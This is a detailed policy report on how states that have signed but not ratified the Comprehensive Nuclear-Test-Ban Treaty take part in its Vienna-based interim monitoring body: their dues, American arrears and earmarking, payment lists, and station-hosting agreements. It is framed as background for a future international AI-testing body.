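# How states outside the nuclear test-ban treaty take part in its monitoring, and what that means for an interim AI body

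## The unratified test-ban treaty and its interim monitoring body

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is a 1996 agreement that forbids all nuclear explosions, military or civil. Thirty years after it opened for signature, it is still not in force because nine states whose ratification it needs, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it. Its monitoring network is operating anyway, and an interim organisation in Vienna collects readings from about 300 stations around the world and passes them on to governments. Some of the governments that have not ratified the treaty help pay for this work, host stations and receive the data.

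A non-ratifying signatory is a state that has signed the treaty but has not completed the formal act that would bind it once the treaty is in force. How far others can rely on such a state's cooperation is an old question in arms control. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence, because any early international body for testing AI systems would probably have to work with powerful members that refuse to bind themselves.

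### What the treaty bans, and why it is not yet law

Article I of the treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), commits each party not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and must not encourage or take part in anyone else's. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) points out that the ban covers all environments and sets no size threshold. (CTBTO is the name of the treaty's future organisation, but the interim body already uses it.) The ban does not cover delivery systems. When China flew a nuclear-capable missile with a dummy warhead over the Pacific in July 2026, its neighbours protested, but the flight would not have breached the treaty even if it had been in force.

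A state becomes a party to a treaty only when the treaty is in force for it, so the test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, has no parties. Britain and France have ratified it and the United States has not, but Article I binds none of the three.

Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force, becoming binding law, 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications. According to the treaty booklet (CTBTO, 2023), the listed states are those that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where negotiators drafted the treaty, and formally took part in its 1996 session. They also had to appear in at least one of two International Atomic Energy Agency tables, one of nuclear power reactors and one of research reactors.

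Having a reactor is a rough proxy for the ability to build a bomb. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a short explainer from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the 44 as the states that have nuclear weapons or the potential to make them. The reasoning behind the rule is that a nuclear power has little wish to give up testing while a rival stays free to test. But requiring all 44 to ratify gives each of them a veto. Before they ratified, Peru and Bangladesh could hold up the treaty just as the United States can now. India objected to the rule during the negotiations and blocked consensus in Geneva, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

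The treaty has no procedure for entering into force without every state listed in Annex 2. If three years pass without entry into force, the states that have ratified may request a conference on how to speed it up, and they have met every second year since 1999. The conference decides by consensus, and signatories that have not ratified may attend only as observers. It can urge the missing states to ratify, but it cannot remove a state from Annex 2, and the treaty's amendment procedure is available only after entry into force.

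### Where the nine missing states stand

In late September 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* put the count at 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. These figures match the CTBTO secretariat's August 2025 count of 187 and 178, plus one of each from Tonga, which Persico (2026) reported in July in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*. In August 2025, 35 of the 44 Annex 2 states, whose ratifications are all needed for the treaty to enter into force, had ratified. Tonga is not an Annex 2 state, so nine of those ratifications are still missing.

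Two published sources differ from this list. The Council on Foreign Relations article includes Indonesia among the states that have not ratified, which would bring the total to ten, but Indonesia ratified in 2012. The Arms Control Association gives 36 Annex 2 ratifications, which was correct until Russia withdrew its ratification. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* and Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, both name the same nine states.

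Five of them have signed but never ratified: the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel. The American case is the best documented. President Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened, but in 1999 the Senate vote fell well short of the required two-thirds majority. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification but did not achieve it. Donald Trump's first administration declined to resubmit the treaty, and Joe Biden's supported it but did not ask the Senate to reconsider it. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied any plan for explosive tests, and by late September 2026 the United States had not carried one out.

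India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the treaty, so they do not belong to its interim body either. North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century. It has done so six times, most recently in September 2017.

Russia signed and ratified the treaty, then revoked its ratification in 2023. According to Kommersant, the motive was parity with the United States, which had already announced that it would not seek to ratify. Because Russia is still a signatory, it has the same legal position as the United States and China and remains a member of the interim monitoring body in Vienna.

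### The interim body in Vienna

The negotiators wanted the verification system to work from the day the treaty entered into force, but a worldwide network takes years to build. The signatories therefore met in New York on 19 November 1996 and set up a Preparatory Commission to build it in advance. The CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996, CTBT/MSS/RES/1) is the Commission's charter and keeps it in existence until the treaty's parties have held their first conference. It sets no end date if that conference never meets.

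According to the CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*, a state automatically becomes a member of the Commission when it signs the treaty, and the Commission is an international organisation separate from the United Nations but linked to it by an agreement of June 2000. Ratifying the treaty gives a state no extra vote in the Commission and no extra data. Germany, which has ratified, and China, which has not, have the same membership status except at the conferences held under Article XIV.

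The members meet in a plenary, usually twice a year. Working Group A prepares decisions on budgets and administration, Working Group B handles verification, and a small Advisory Group of financial experts assists them. According to Mayhew and Höfter in *Navigating the CTBTO*, Vienna-based diplomats attend Working Group A for two or three days, while Working Group B meets for about ten days and draws technical experts from capitals.

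All of these organs try to decide by consensus. When consensus fails, the founding resolution requires the chair to defer the vote for 24 hours and keep trying to reach it. After that, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide a matter of substance. One objecting member can therefore delay a decision but has no formal veto.

The Provisional Technical Secretariat is the Commission's staff. In mid-2025 it had 340 people from 92 countries, all nationals of signatory states, as the resolution requires. The Commission had a budget of $139.3 million for 2025. Since 1997, its members have provided the equivalent of about $3.1 billion, roughly four fifths of it for verification.

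Most of that money has gone into two things. The first is the International Monitoring System (IMS), a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Its seismic stations (50 primary and 120 auxiliary) detect shaking in the ground. Another 80 stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and half of these are also meant to detect radioactive gases, which can leak from an underground blast. Sixty infrasound stations pick up very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere, and eleven hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans. By June 2025 the Commission and the host states had installed 301 of the 321 stations, and the Commission had certified that 292 met its technical specifications.

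The second is the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, which receives, processes and distributes what the stations record.

Both operate provisionally, before the treaty that provides for them has entered into force, and the members disagree about how far this should go. Mayhew and Höfter report that some signatories regard the network until then as a provisional deployment for qualification purposes that does not need full maintenance. Others reply that neglecting the stations now will cost much more later, and that they already deliver useful data. Both sides can cite the founding text, which authorises provisional operation "as necessary" without defining what is necessary. A member that wants a more limited network can therefore argue for one in Working Group A without refusing to cooperate.

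### One reading, from the ground to the capitals

When the ground shakes near a primary seismic station, the station's instrument records the motion. The host state owns and operates the station, so it holds the record at this stage. Equipment on site authenticates the data so that staff in Vienna can check that nobody has altered them.

The reading then travels over the Global Communications Infrastructure, a closed network of satellite, terrestrial and broadband links. The treaty's Protocol allows the station to transmit either directly to the IDC or through a national data centre, which the host government runs. Primary stations should send data continuously, while auxiliary stations send a particular stretch of data when the IDC requests it.

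In Vienna, software detects the signal and matches it with signals from other stations to estimate where and when the event happened, and analysts then review the result. The IDC issues lists of every signal detected and a bulletin of located events, with a margin of uncertainty for each. For a further bulletin, it uses standard screening criteria to filter out events that look like earthquakes, mining blasts or other non-nuclear events, and scores how well each event meets them. For air samples, the station sends a radiation spectrum, and one of the laboratories may re-examine the sample.

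Finally, the IDC distributes about 14 terabytes of data and products each year. The Protocol grants "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to States Parties, but while there are none, the IDC serves the signatories. A signatory that has not ratified the treaty can therefore use readings from other countries' stations as well as its own.

The Protocol leaves the final judgement on the nature of any event to states, and the IDC does not declare that an event was a nuclear test. Two governments can therefore receive the same bulletin and reach opposite conclusions.

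### What a signatory owes before entry into force

Three sources of obligation apply to a signatory today, and they differ a good deal in who can enforce them.

| Duty | Where it comes from | What it requires | Who can enforce it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues | Founding resolution, paragraph 5 | Every signatory pays a yearly share of the Commission's costs, on a scale adapted from the UN's | The Commission. A member whose bill stays unpaid for 365 days loses its vote. The resolution provides no other penalty |
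| Duties in a facility agreement | A separate agreement between the Commission and a host state | Whatever the two sides have agreed, for example quick customs clearance and tax exemption for station equipment. It applies only to hosts that have such an agreement | The Commission, as the other party, through negotiation and any dispute procedure in the agreement |
| Duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose | Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and customary law | The signatory refrains from acts that would empty the treaty of its point, above all a nuclear test | Other states, by protest or, where both sides accept a court's jurisdiction, by a lawsuit. The Commission has no power to rule on a breach |

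The table does not list sending data as a separate duty because the treaty's duty to do so has not yet taken effect. Article IV commits each party to provide data from its national stations in the IMS and forbids parties to interfere with the verification system. Those clauses address States Parties, so they start to apply on the day the treaty enters into force.

The founding resolution does not fill the gap for the interim period, because none of its 22 paragraphs obliges a host to transmit anything. Under the resolution, the Commission must supervise and coordinate provisional operation, and the appendix lists a "formal basis" for that operation among the Commission's future tasks.

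That leaves the facility agreement, under which the Commission builds, maintains and upgrades stations in a particular country. If an agreement includes a promise to transmit data, that promise is an ordinary international obligation, whether or not the CTBT enters into force. But many host states have no agreement. The CTBTO secretariat's latest published figures, from July 2023, show signed agreements with 50 of the 89 host states, 42 of them in force. The Commission also has contracts or similar arrangements for running 170 certified stations and gas-detection systems. These can set terms for an operator's work, but a service contract is a weak basis for holding a government to a commitment.

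So no general rule currently requires a host to send data. Some hosts may have committed to it in individual agreements, and the rest send data voluntarily.

### Does Article 18 still bind a state that says it will not ratify?

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that has signed a treaty not yet in force to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose "until it shall have made its intention clear not to become a party". The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention either, so the rule applies to it only as customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as binding.

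In 2018 the first Trump administration announced in its Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, that it would not seek Senate approval of the CTBT. It also pledged not to resume explosive testing unless necessary for the safety and effectiveness of the arsenal. The announcement raised the question of whether the duty still applied.

The argument that it did starts from the wording of Article 18, which requires a clear intention but prescribes no form. A published policy of the executive branch is about as clear a statement of intention as governments make. The exception in the pledge also supports the argument, because a state that still felt a legal duty not to test would be unlikely to reserve the right to test when it judged this necessary.

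However, declining to ask the Senate is a decision about what one administration will do, not an announcement that the United States will never become a party. The United States has made that stronger kind of statement about other treaties. In 2002 it wrote to the UN Secretary-General that it did not intend to join the treaty founding the International Criminal Court and accepted no legal obligations from its signature, and in 2019 it sent a similar letter about the Arms Trade Treaty. It sent no such letter with the 2018 review. The review also promised continued support for the Preparatory Commission and its monitoring, and the next administration reaffirmed American support for the treaty, which suggests that the United States had not abandoned it.

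The second reading looks stronger, mainly because of those two letters. No court has settled the matter, however, and a future administration could end the argument with a short letter to the UN. Under Article 18, the duty binds states that have ratified only as long as entry into force "is not unduly delayed", and thirty years is a long delay. The clause on states that have only signed has no such limit. On a literal reading, France, which has ratified, may therefore have a better excuse for testing than the United States, which has only signed.

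Even if the duty survives, it covers little of the interim body's work in Vienna. In 2016 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, jointly stated that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the CTBT's object and purpose. It would be much harder to show that an unpaid bill or a seismometer that has stopped sending data does so, since a state can reverse either within weeks. Diplomats often use similar language more loosely. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that the European Union, at Working Group B in August 2026, asked all states to avoid actions against the treaty's purpose. The appeal included countries that never signed the treaty and so have no duty under Article 18, so it is best read as a political request.

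### Selective participation

A non-ratifying signatory therefore has a seat, owes financial contributions and can access the data, but has few enforceable duties. This allows selective participation, in which a state takes part in some of a body's work but not all of it, and declines binding obligations. In the Vienna system, states do this through four channels.

Members take part through money, hosting, data and votes, of which money is the most formal. A member can pay its assessed contribution, which is its share of the budget under the agreed scale, or it can pay late, pay part or refuse. It can also make voluntary contributions to projects it likes. Hosting means letting the Commission build, certify and maintain the stations that the treaty assigns to the member's territory. Data covers what those stations send to Vienna, how continuously they send it, and whether they keep sending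 it when that is inconvenient for the state. Members also have a say in the plenary and the working groups, where a state that has not ratified helps set the budget and the technical rules for everyone else.

A state's record in one channel is weak evidence about its record in the others. It may pay its dues in full but send no data from a finished station, or send data reliably while its dues go unpaid. None of the four channels includes on-site inspection, a search of the place where an explosion may have happened. No state can demand an inspection before the treaty enters into force, so no state has yet had to refuse one.

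## Paying: how dues are assessed, withheld and enforced

Payment is the only form of participation in which the Commission bills every signatory and can penalise members that don't pay. The secretariat also regularly publishes the names of members that have paid, which creates a public record. For the United States, that record includes twenty-five years of late and partial payments, as well as gifts.

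### From the budget to the bill

Every two years the secretariat drafts a programme and budget. As Mayhew and Höfter describe the procedure, the Advisory Group and the two working groups consider the draft in turn, and the plenary then approves spending for the first year. For the second year it mostly adjusts for prices. By tradition the budget rises only with inflation, but members did not allow even an inflation increase for 2026. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the budget at $139.31 million in both 2025 and 2026.

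The Commission collects this money in two currencies to limit its exposure to exchange rates. The 2025 budget consisted of $81.5 million and €57.8 million, and the total of $139.31 million counts one euro as one dollar. If the euro cost $1.15, members would need about $148 million to pay the same budget. A government that budgets in dollars at the official one-to-one rate can therefore set aside too little without having decided to withhold anything.

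Each member's share follows the UN scale of assessments, a table of percentages that the General Assembly sets every three years, mainly according to national income. No state pays more than 22%, a ceiling that affects only the United States. Because some UN members, such as India and Saudi Arabia, have not signed the treaty, the Commission adjusts the scale so that its members' shares add up to 100%. The simplest adjustment divides each state's UN share by the signatories' combined share. If non-signatories made up 2.5% of the UN scale, a UN share of 20% would become 20 ÷ 0.975, or about 20.5%.

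On the UN scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22%, China about 20% and Russia about 2%. The Commission adjusts these rates, but its payment lists do not give the adjusted figures. *CTBTO Preparatory Commission Verification Regime at Risk* (2017), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, puts the American share of the Commission's budget at 22% for 2016. If that share still holds, the American bill is about $30.6 million. China's, at 20%, would be about $27.9 million. The two largest bills, which together cover about 42% of the budget, thus go to states that have not ratified the treaty.

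Ratifying would not change the formula for a state's dues. Article II of the treaty (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) divides the future organisation's costs among the treaty's parties on the same adjusted UN scale. It also deducts what they have paid to the Preparatory Commission from their later contributions. Today's dues are therefore partly an advance payment, but only for states that eventually ratify.

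### What a defaulter loses

The 365-day limit on unpaid bills runs from the day a member receives the Commission's request. A member that loses its vote gets it back when the money arrives. The plenary can let a member in default vote if it accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. That exception could help a country at war or in a financial crisis, but it would be hard to apply to a rich country whose legislature had declined to provide the money.

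Many members are in arrears, some for years, according to Mayhew and Höfter. Losing the vote is a mild penalty because members decide by consensus and seldom vote. States in arrears also receive the same data bulletins as those that have paid, so a government that mainly wants the data has little reason to pay on time.

### The American inspection carve-out

Congress argued over funding for the Commission before the Senate voted on the treaty. In July 1998 a Senate subcommittee cut the Clinton administration's request, and on 1 September the full Senate restored all $28.9 million by 49 votes to 44. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Restores CTBT PrepCom Funding* (1998), some opponents took the narrow margin as a sign that the treaty would fall short of the 67 votes it needed. It did fall short thirteen months later, when 48 senators voted for ratification.

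George W. Bush's administration opposed the treaty but wanted its monitoring. In August 2001 it decided to keep funding the IMS and to stop funding or taking part in other work, notably preparations for on-site inspections. Bleek, in *White House to Partially Fund Test Ban Implementing Body*, reported an internal State Department estimate that the rejected activities made up almost 4.5% of the Commission's budget. That was about $900,000 of the $20 million the United States owed for 2002. The Washington Times (2007) dated the decision to 2002 and put the amount at about $800,000 of roughly $23 million in annual dues, or about 3.5%. Both dates fit a policy that the administration announced in 2001 and first applied to the 2002 bill.

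The policy was a compromise within the administration. Some officials saw no duty to fund the treaty's organisation if the United States was not going to ratify. Others thought the country could benefit from both monitoring and inspections without ratifying. The argument for withholding the inspection money was that inspections would not work well enough to catch cheats.

The announcement caused more concern in Vienna than the sum would suggest. Several countries asked the United States to reconsider, and the Russian foreign ministry said the step did not match the obligations signatories had assumed. One foreign official told Bleek that Washington wanted to show it was "not 100 percent on board" while still benefiting from the monitoring. A diplomat there said the Commission was also reviewing whether states that had signed but not ratified should keep their access to the data. Those states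 still have access, so the Commission never used the one sanction that might have mattered to Washington.

### Three suspensions in three years

The United States left much larger sums unpaid over the next few years, mostly for budgetary and administrative reasons. In 2006 the State Department asked Congress for only $14 million towards dues of about $23 million, citing cuts across its whole budget. The following year it meant to ask for more but missed an internal deadline for revising its figures. By May 2007 the United States owed $38 million in contributions dating back to 2002.

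The Washington Times reported that month that the United States had lost its vote the week before, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) dated the suspension from 1 January. The January date is more likely to be right, because the service also dated the next two suspensions to 1 January, as one would expect if the yearly bills arrive around the turn of the year.

The United States paid $10 million on 4 June 2007, the Congressional Research Service reported in July. It paid another $3.5 million around the start of October, which restored its vote, according to a later report from the Service that year. The total of $13.5 million was close to the $14 million that Congress had approved but the State Department had not yet sent in May. It was far less than the $38 million, most likely because that figure included the 2007 bill of about $23 million, which was not yet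 a year old. That would leave about $15 million of overdue debt, most of which the two payments would have cleared.

The United States lost its vote again on 1 January 2008. The administration had requested $18 million for that fiscal year, the House had passed $10 million and a Senate committee had recommended $28 million. Congress settled on $23.8 million, and the United States paid that amount on 25 February, which restored its vote (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The administration then requested only $9.9 million for the next year, less than half of a normal bill. Medalia's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) reports a third suspension on 1 January 2009.

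There is little sign that the penalty brought the money in. The 2008 payment matched the new appropriation to the nearest $100,000, so the United States probably regained its vote because Congress had released funds, not because losing it had alarmed anyone. In 2007 most of the political appointees who handled the issue seemed unworried by the suspension, and some pointed out that the data would keep arriving. Intelligence officials and some civil servants cared more, since the Commission could build stations in countries closed to the United States. One official told The Washington Times that no Americans could work for the Commission until the United States paid its arrears, but the founding resolution contains no such penalty.

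CTBTO officials worried that other countries would copy the United States and withhold their dues. Later collection rates show little sign of this. Members paid more than 90% of their assessments in both 2022 and 2023, and China paid in full in 2025, when the United States did not.

### Gifts on top of dues

American budget requests rose again under Barack Obama. For the 2014 fiscal year, the administration asked for $31 million in dues and a further $1 million as a special contribution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2013). A later edition reports a request of $33 million for 2016. The Commission's budget was about $120 million, so a 22% share would have been roughly $26 million. The higher request may include gifts or an allowance for the cost of euros, so requests are a poor guide to the exact bill.

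A voluntary contribution does not reduce a member's dues, and the donor can stop giving at any time. Donors can also give in kind, by supplying equipment, software or the time of experts whose salaries they pay. The American gifts include software that Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, has developed to replace the system the IDC uses to process station data.

The CTBTO's annual report names the United States among 13 states that made voluntary or in-kind contributions in 2025. The United States also left part of its assessed contribution unpaid that year. Donated software may be very valuable to the IDC, but the IDC still needs money to pay the staff who run it.

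The United States spends some money directly on its own stations, which keeps data flowing but adds nothing to the Commission's funds. The US Defense Department has a budget line for improving and sustaining these stations, and HigherGov, a site that tracks federal programmes and contracts, describes plans to bring a 32nd station into operation in fiscal 2026.

China has given on a smaller scale. It helped pay for a publication from a CTBTO research fellowship for young scholars, according to a note in the publication (CTBTO, 2026). China is not among the 13 donors that the annual report names for 2025.

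Members can also help by letting the Commission keep surplus cash. It kept $12.4 million of its $26.1 million surplus from 2022 and 2023 this way, including $9.9 million for maintaining and replacing station equipment.

### The 2017 bills and what Congress enacted

On 7 February 2017 Representative Joe Wilson and Senator Tom Cotton, both Republicans, introduced matching bills to cut off American funding for the Commission, except for the IMS (Wilson's version is U.S. House of Representatives, *To restrict funding for the Preparatory Commission*, 2017). They had first tried this after UN Security Council Resolution 2310, in September 2016, called on states to bring the treaty into force soon and to keep their moratoria on testing.

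Besides restricting funding, the bills declared that the resolution did not oblige the United States to refrain from acts against the treaty's object and purpose. The Arms Control Association's *Amendment on CTBTO Funding Undermines Global Test Ban* warned that this could weaken the duty not to test that the United States accepted by signing the treaty. According to Sanders-Zakre's summary in *Defense Bill Restricts CTBTO Funding*, supporters replied that a treaty the Senate has not ratified should neither bind the country nor cost it money.

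Critics also raised a practical objection, because the bills exempted the stations but did not mention the IDC. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the network would go on collecting raw data while the Commission lost the means to analyse them properly, and that unprocessed data are of little use to most states. The objection is sound, because only a few governments, including the American one, could do the analysis themselves. The others would have to rely on Washington's account of what had happened.

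The House adopted Wilson's text by voice vote as an amendment to the yearly defence authorisation bill. The Senate's bill had nothing similar, so negotiators from the two chambers settled the wording. Their compromise, Section 1279E, bars American money for the Commission except for the IMS and, in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary, for "disseminating related analysis". The second exception largely meets the complaint about the IDC. President Trump signed the bill on 12 December 2017. The restriction was still law in June 2026, when Representative Bill Foster proposed its repeal in an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

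The law's cost to the Commission depends on how the executive branch applies it. The Arms Control Association's *Final NDAA Restricts CTBTO Funding* judged that it might not materially change the money available for the IMS, but objected to the signal it sent. The accounting supports the first point. Monitoring and data processing cost far more than the 22% of the budget that the United States owes, so the Commission can spend every American dollar on them and pay for inspections and outreach with other members' money. The restriction therefore has no practical effect unless Washington deducts the excluded activities from its payment. At the old estimate of 4.5%, that deduction would be about $1.4 million a year.

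### The payment lists for 2025 and 2026

The secretariat lists the members that have paid the current year's bill in full and those that have paid part of it. A member in neither group has no recorded payment. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) shows the position on 31 December 2025. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026), which has several editions, is the same list for the following year's bill.

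| List | United States | China | Russia | Members paid in full | Members paid in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTBTO, 31 December 2025 (2025 bill) | Part | Full | Full | 104 | 20 |
| CTBTO, 7 June 2026 (2026 bill) | Not listed | Part | Full | 90 | 27 |
| CTBTO, 21 June 2026 | Not listed | Part | Part | 91 | 28 |
| CTBTO, 26 July 2026 | Not listed | Part | Part | 94 | 27 |
| CTBTO, 9 August 2026 | Not listed | Part | Part | 95 | 27 |
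| CTBTO, 23 August 2026 | Not listed | Part | Part | 95 | 27 |

A member's listed payment status can improve or worsen during a year. Argentina and Egypt moved from part to full payment between late June and late July 2026, while Russia moved from full to part payment within two weeks in June. The lists do not include reasons for these changes. Governments do not normally take back money they have paid, so a correction or a bill in the second currency seems a more likely explanation for Russia's move than a change of policy.

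The lists also leave out the amounts. A part-payer may owe almost its whole bill or only a few hundred dollars, and China's listing as a part-payer in August 2026 could mean either. It is also unclear whether a credit from an old surplus counts as a payment. If it does, a state might appear as a part-payer without having sent any money that year. Each list covers a single year's bill, so a member can have paid in full for 2026 and still owe money from 2015.

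The annual report shows that by the end of 2025 members had paid 84.3% of the dollar portion of that year's dues and 83.5% of the euro portion, down from 95.4% and 93.4% a year earlier. At the budget's exchange rate, about $22.3 million was unpaid. The American bill was about $30.6 million, so even if the United States owed the entire unpaid amount, it had paid at least roughly $8.3 million.

The United States probably paid more than that minimum. At the 2024 collection rates, only about $7.6 million would have been missing, so the drop in those rates cost the Commission about $14.8 million. China and Russia had paid in full, and no other member that still owed money has a bill close to that amount. The United States therefore probably accounted for most of the drop, which would mean that it paid roughly half of what it owed. This assumes it had paid its 2024 dues by the end of that year.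 If it had not, its unpaid balance for 2025 was larger.

If the United States still had not paid that balance a year after the bill arrived, it lost its vote again under the rule around the start of 2026. The published lists do not record suspensions. The United States cannot lose its vote over the 2026 bill until about January 2027.

US budget papers do not explain why the United States is missing from the 2026 lists. Congress did not pass the State Department's budget for the fiscal year until 3 February 2026, four months late, according to an update to Congressional Research Service (2025). The delay might explain a missing payment in February but is unlikely to explain one in late August. The budget's explanatory statement, on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website, required the department to brief Congress within 30 days on arrears to international organisations and any resulting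 loss of votes. That request covered the two main accounts for such organisations and for peacekeeping, but the test-ban dues have traditionally come from a third account.

For that third account, OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs* reproduces the White House budget office's division of the money available in 2025 and 2026. It lists $95 million for the International Atomic Energy Agency, nothing specifically for the test-ban body, and $31 million marked "unallocated". The unallocated amount is close to the American dues, but that may be a coincidence. The document gives no purpose for the money and does not show whether the United States has decided to pay or refuse.

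### What a missing 22% would do

If a member assessed at 22% paid nothing for a year, the Commission would lose about $30.6 million of its $139.31 million budget, or a little over eleven weeks of spending. If it spent evenly and had no other funds, it would run out of money in the second week of October. If a member with China's share of about 20% paid nothing, the Commission would lose a little over ten weeks of spending. Each percentage point of difference between the Commission's rate for a member and the UN's would change the shortfall by about $1.4 million, or half a week of spending.

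The Commission has other money to draw on. In 2025 it spent about $158 million, more than that year's budget, by using $35.4 million from its capital investment fund and multi-year funds. It also left $5.3 million of its general fund budget unspent, despite the poor collection rate. It can therefore get through one year of poor collection, but several in a row would probably force it to delay replacing equipment while many stations are reaching the end of their working lives.

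A long default could also affect the stations. In November 2016 Lassina Zerbo, then head of the secretariat, warned that other hosts might start closing their stations if the United States stopped paying. ExchangeMonitor's *CTBTO Chief Highlights Nuke Test Detection System Progress, Need for U.S. Support* (2016) reports that representatives of developing countries had asked him why they should host a station for the benefit of a few states that would not ratify. Zerbo was asking for money, and no host is known to have closed a station over American arrears. But his warning remains untested, because the United States has not yet gone several years in a row without paying.

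### Late, partial and earmarked payments compared

A member can restrict what its dues pay for in two ways. It can subtract the cost of the activities it rejects, which leaves an unpaid balance in the accounts. The United States decided to do this in 2001. Or it can pay the whole bill and attach a condition on how the money is used, which Section 1279E permits.

| Practice | How it shows in the payment lists | Effect on the collection rate | Effect on the vote |
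|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | The member is missing or a part-payer for months, then moves to full payment | None at year's end, unless the money arrives after 31 December | None if the member pays within 365 days |
| Part payment | The member stays among the part-payers | Falls by the unpaid balance | Lost after 365 days, unless the plenary makes an exception |
| Earmarking by deduction | Identical to part payment | Falls slightly: the American deduction of 2002 was about 1% of the Commission's budget | On a strict reading, the same as for part payment |
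| Earmarking by condition | The member appears as a full payer | None | None |

Late payment mainly causes a cash-flow problem, which the Commission can plan around if the member is late every year. Part payment does more harm because the shortfall remains, and members that paid on time must either accept less work for their money or make up the difference. A member may also set conditions on which tasks its money can fund. This costs the Commission nothing as long as the total stays the same, but it matters politically because it puts on record which tasks the member rejects. The evidence of these conditions is in national law, not in the Commission's accounts.

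While a bill is unpaid, an outsider often cannot tell these practices apart. The United States would appear the same way on the list of 23 August 2026 whether it intended to pay in the autumn or had decided not to pay.

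## Hosting: the steps to a working station and where a government can stop

Hosting is easier to check than payment, because a station is either at its assigned site or not, and the CTBTO publishes the status of each one. But a government that wants to hold back rarely has to refuse. It can simply not act, since nearly all of the eight steps between a station's listing in the treaty and the replacement of its worn-out equipment require the host to do something.

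### From the station list to a legal agreement

The station list, an annex to the treaty's Protocol, names every station and laboratory in the IMS, together called facilities. Negotiators settled the list in 1996, so a government that signed the treaty also accepted its share of the network. Being listed costs a government nothing and does not oblige it to build while the treaty is not in force. Pakistan has not signed the treaty but has two stations on the list.

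Four stations have no host, and CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Global Overview* (2019) marks them "to be determined". The station numbers roughly follow the alphabetical order of the hosts, and all four fall where India would come, so the drafters probably meant them for India before it rejected the text.

The next step is a facility agreement. According to CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*, a host that signs one commits to testing, operating and maintaining the station, supplying its utilities and sending its data to Vienna, even before the treaty is in force. These agreements create a duty to send data, which the founding resolution does not. They cost the host little beyond some tax and customs revenue.

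The host government decides whether to sign a facility agreement, and the armed forces may influence the decision. A colonel-general signed Russia's in March 2005. Under Article 24, quoted in CTBTO's *Russian Federation signs Facility Agreement*, the agreement took effect only once Russia had completed its internal procedures, which took 21 months. Israel took almost ten years, from September 2004 to February 2014. Nine hosts have signed but not completed their domestic procedures, including Sri Lanka, which signed in June 2000.

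At the end of 2025 the count still stood at 50 of 89 hosts, with 42 agreements in force, according to the CTBTO's annual report. The July 2023 date that the secretariat had earlier given for these totals is probably a slip, because they are right only if they include Indonesia's agreement, which took effect in April 2025. Côte d'Ivoire became the 51st signatory on 19 March 2026, as CTBTO (2026) announced. That leaves 38 hosts without an agreement. (The CTBTO's page on the subject gives 39, but its own country list has 38 blanks.)

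The lack of an agreement is weak evidence that a state is reluctant. Germany and Japan have none, and Côte d'Ivoire's two stations were certified by March 2019, seven years before it signed one. But an agreement does make the work easier. The CTBTO said its agreement with Russia gave it legal authority to work at every Russian site, and within about two years it had certified several more stations there. Without an agreement, the secretariat presumably has to settle access, customs and tax through contracts or case by case.

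### Building, testing and certifying

Before construction, specialists survey the site. They measure background noise, such as wind at an infrasound site, and check for power and communications. The secretariat judges whether the site is good enough, but the host decides when the surveyors may come. If the assigned spot is unsuitable, the two sides have to agree on another, and the host can delay that agreement for as long as it likes. The CTBTO's text of the treaty requires verification in the "least intrusive manner possible", so a cautious government has a respectable argument for restricting access.

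The Commission normally pays for construction, though a host may choose to cover the cost. Between 1997 and 2025 the Commission put $557.57 million, about 18% of its total budget, into the fund for installing and upgrading stations. The host supplies land and permits and clears the equipment through customs. In 2025 the secretariat delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries. When customs holds up a shipment, the secretariat in Vienna cannot tell whether the customs office is overworked or was told to delay it.

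Some delays have physical causes. CTBTO's *Beating snowstorms, Russia's last Primary Seismic station is installed* describes a multi-million-euro project at Peleduy in Siberia, nearly 6,000 kilometres east of Moscow. Crews finished it in late October 2021 after snowstorms and technical problems.

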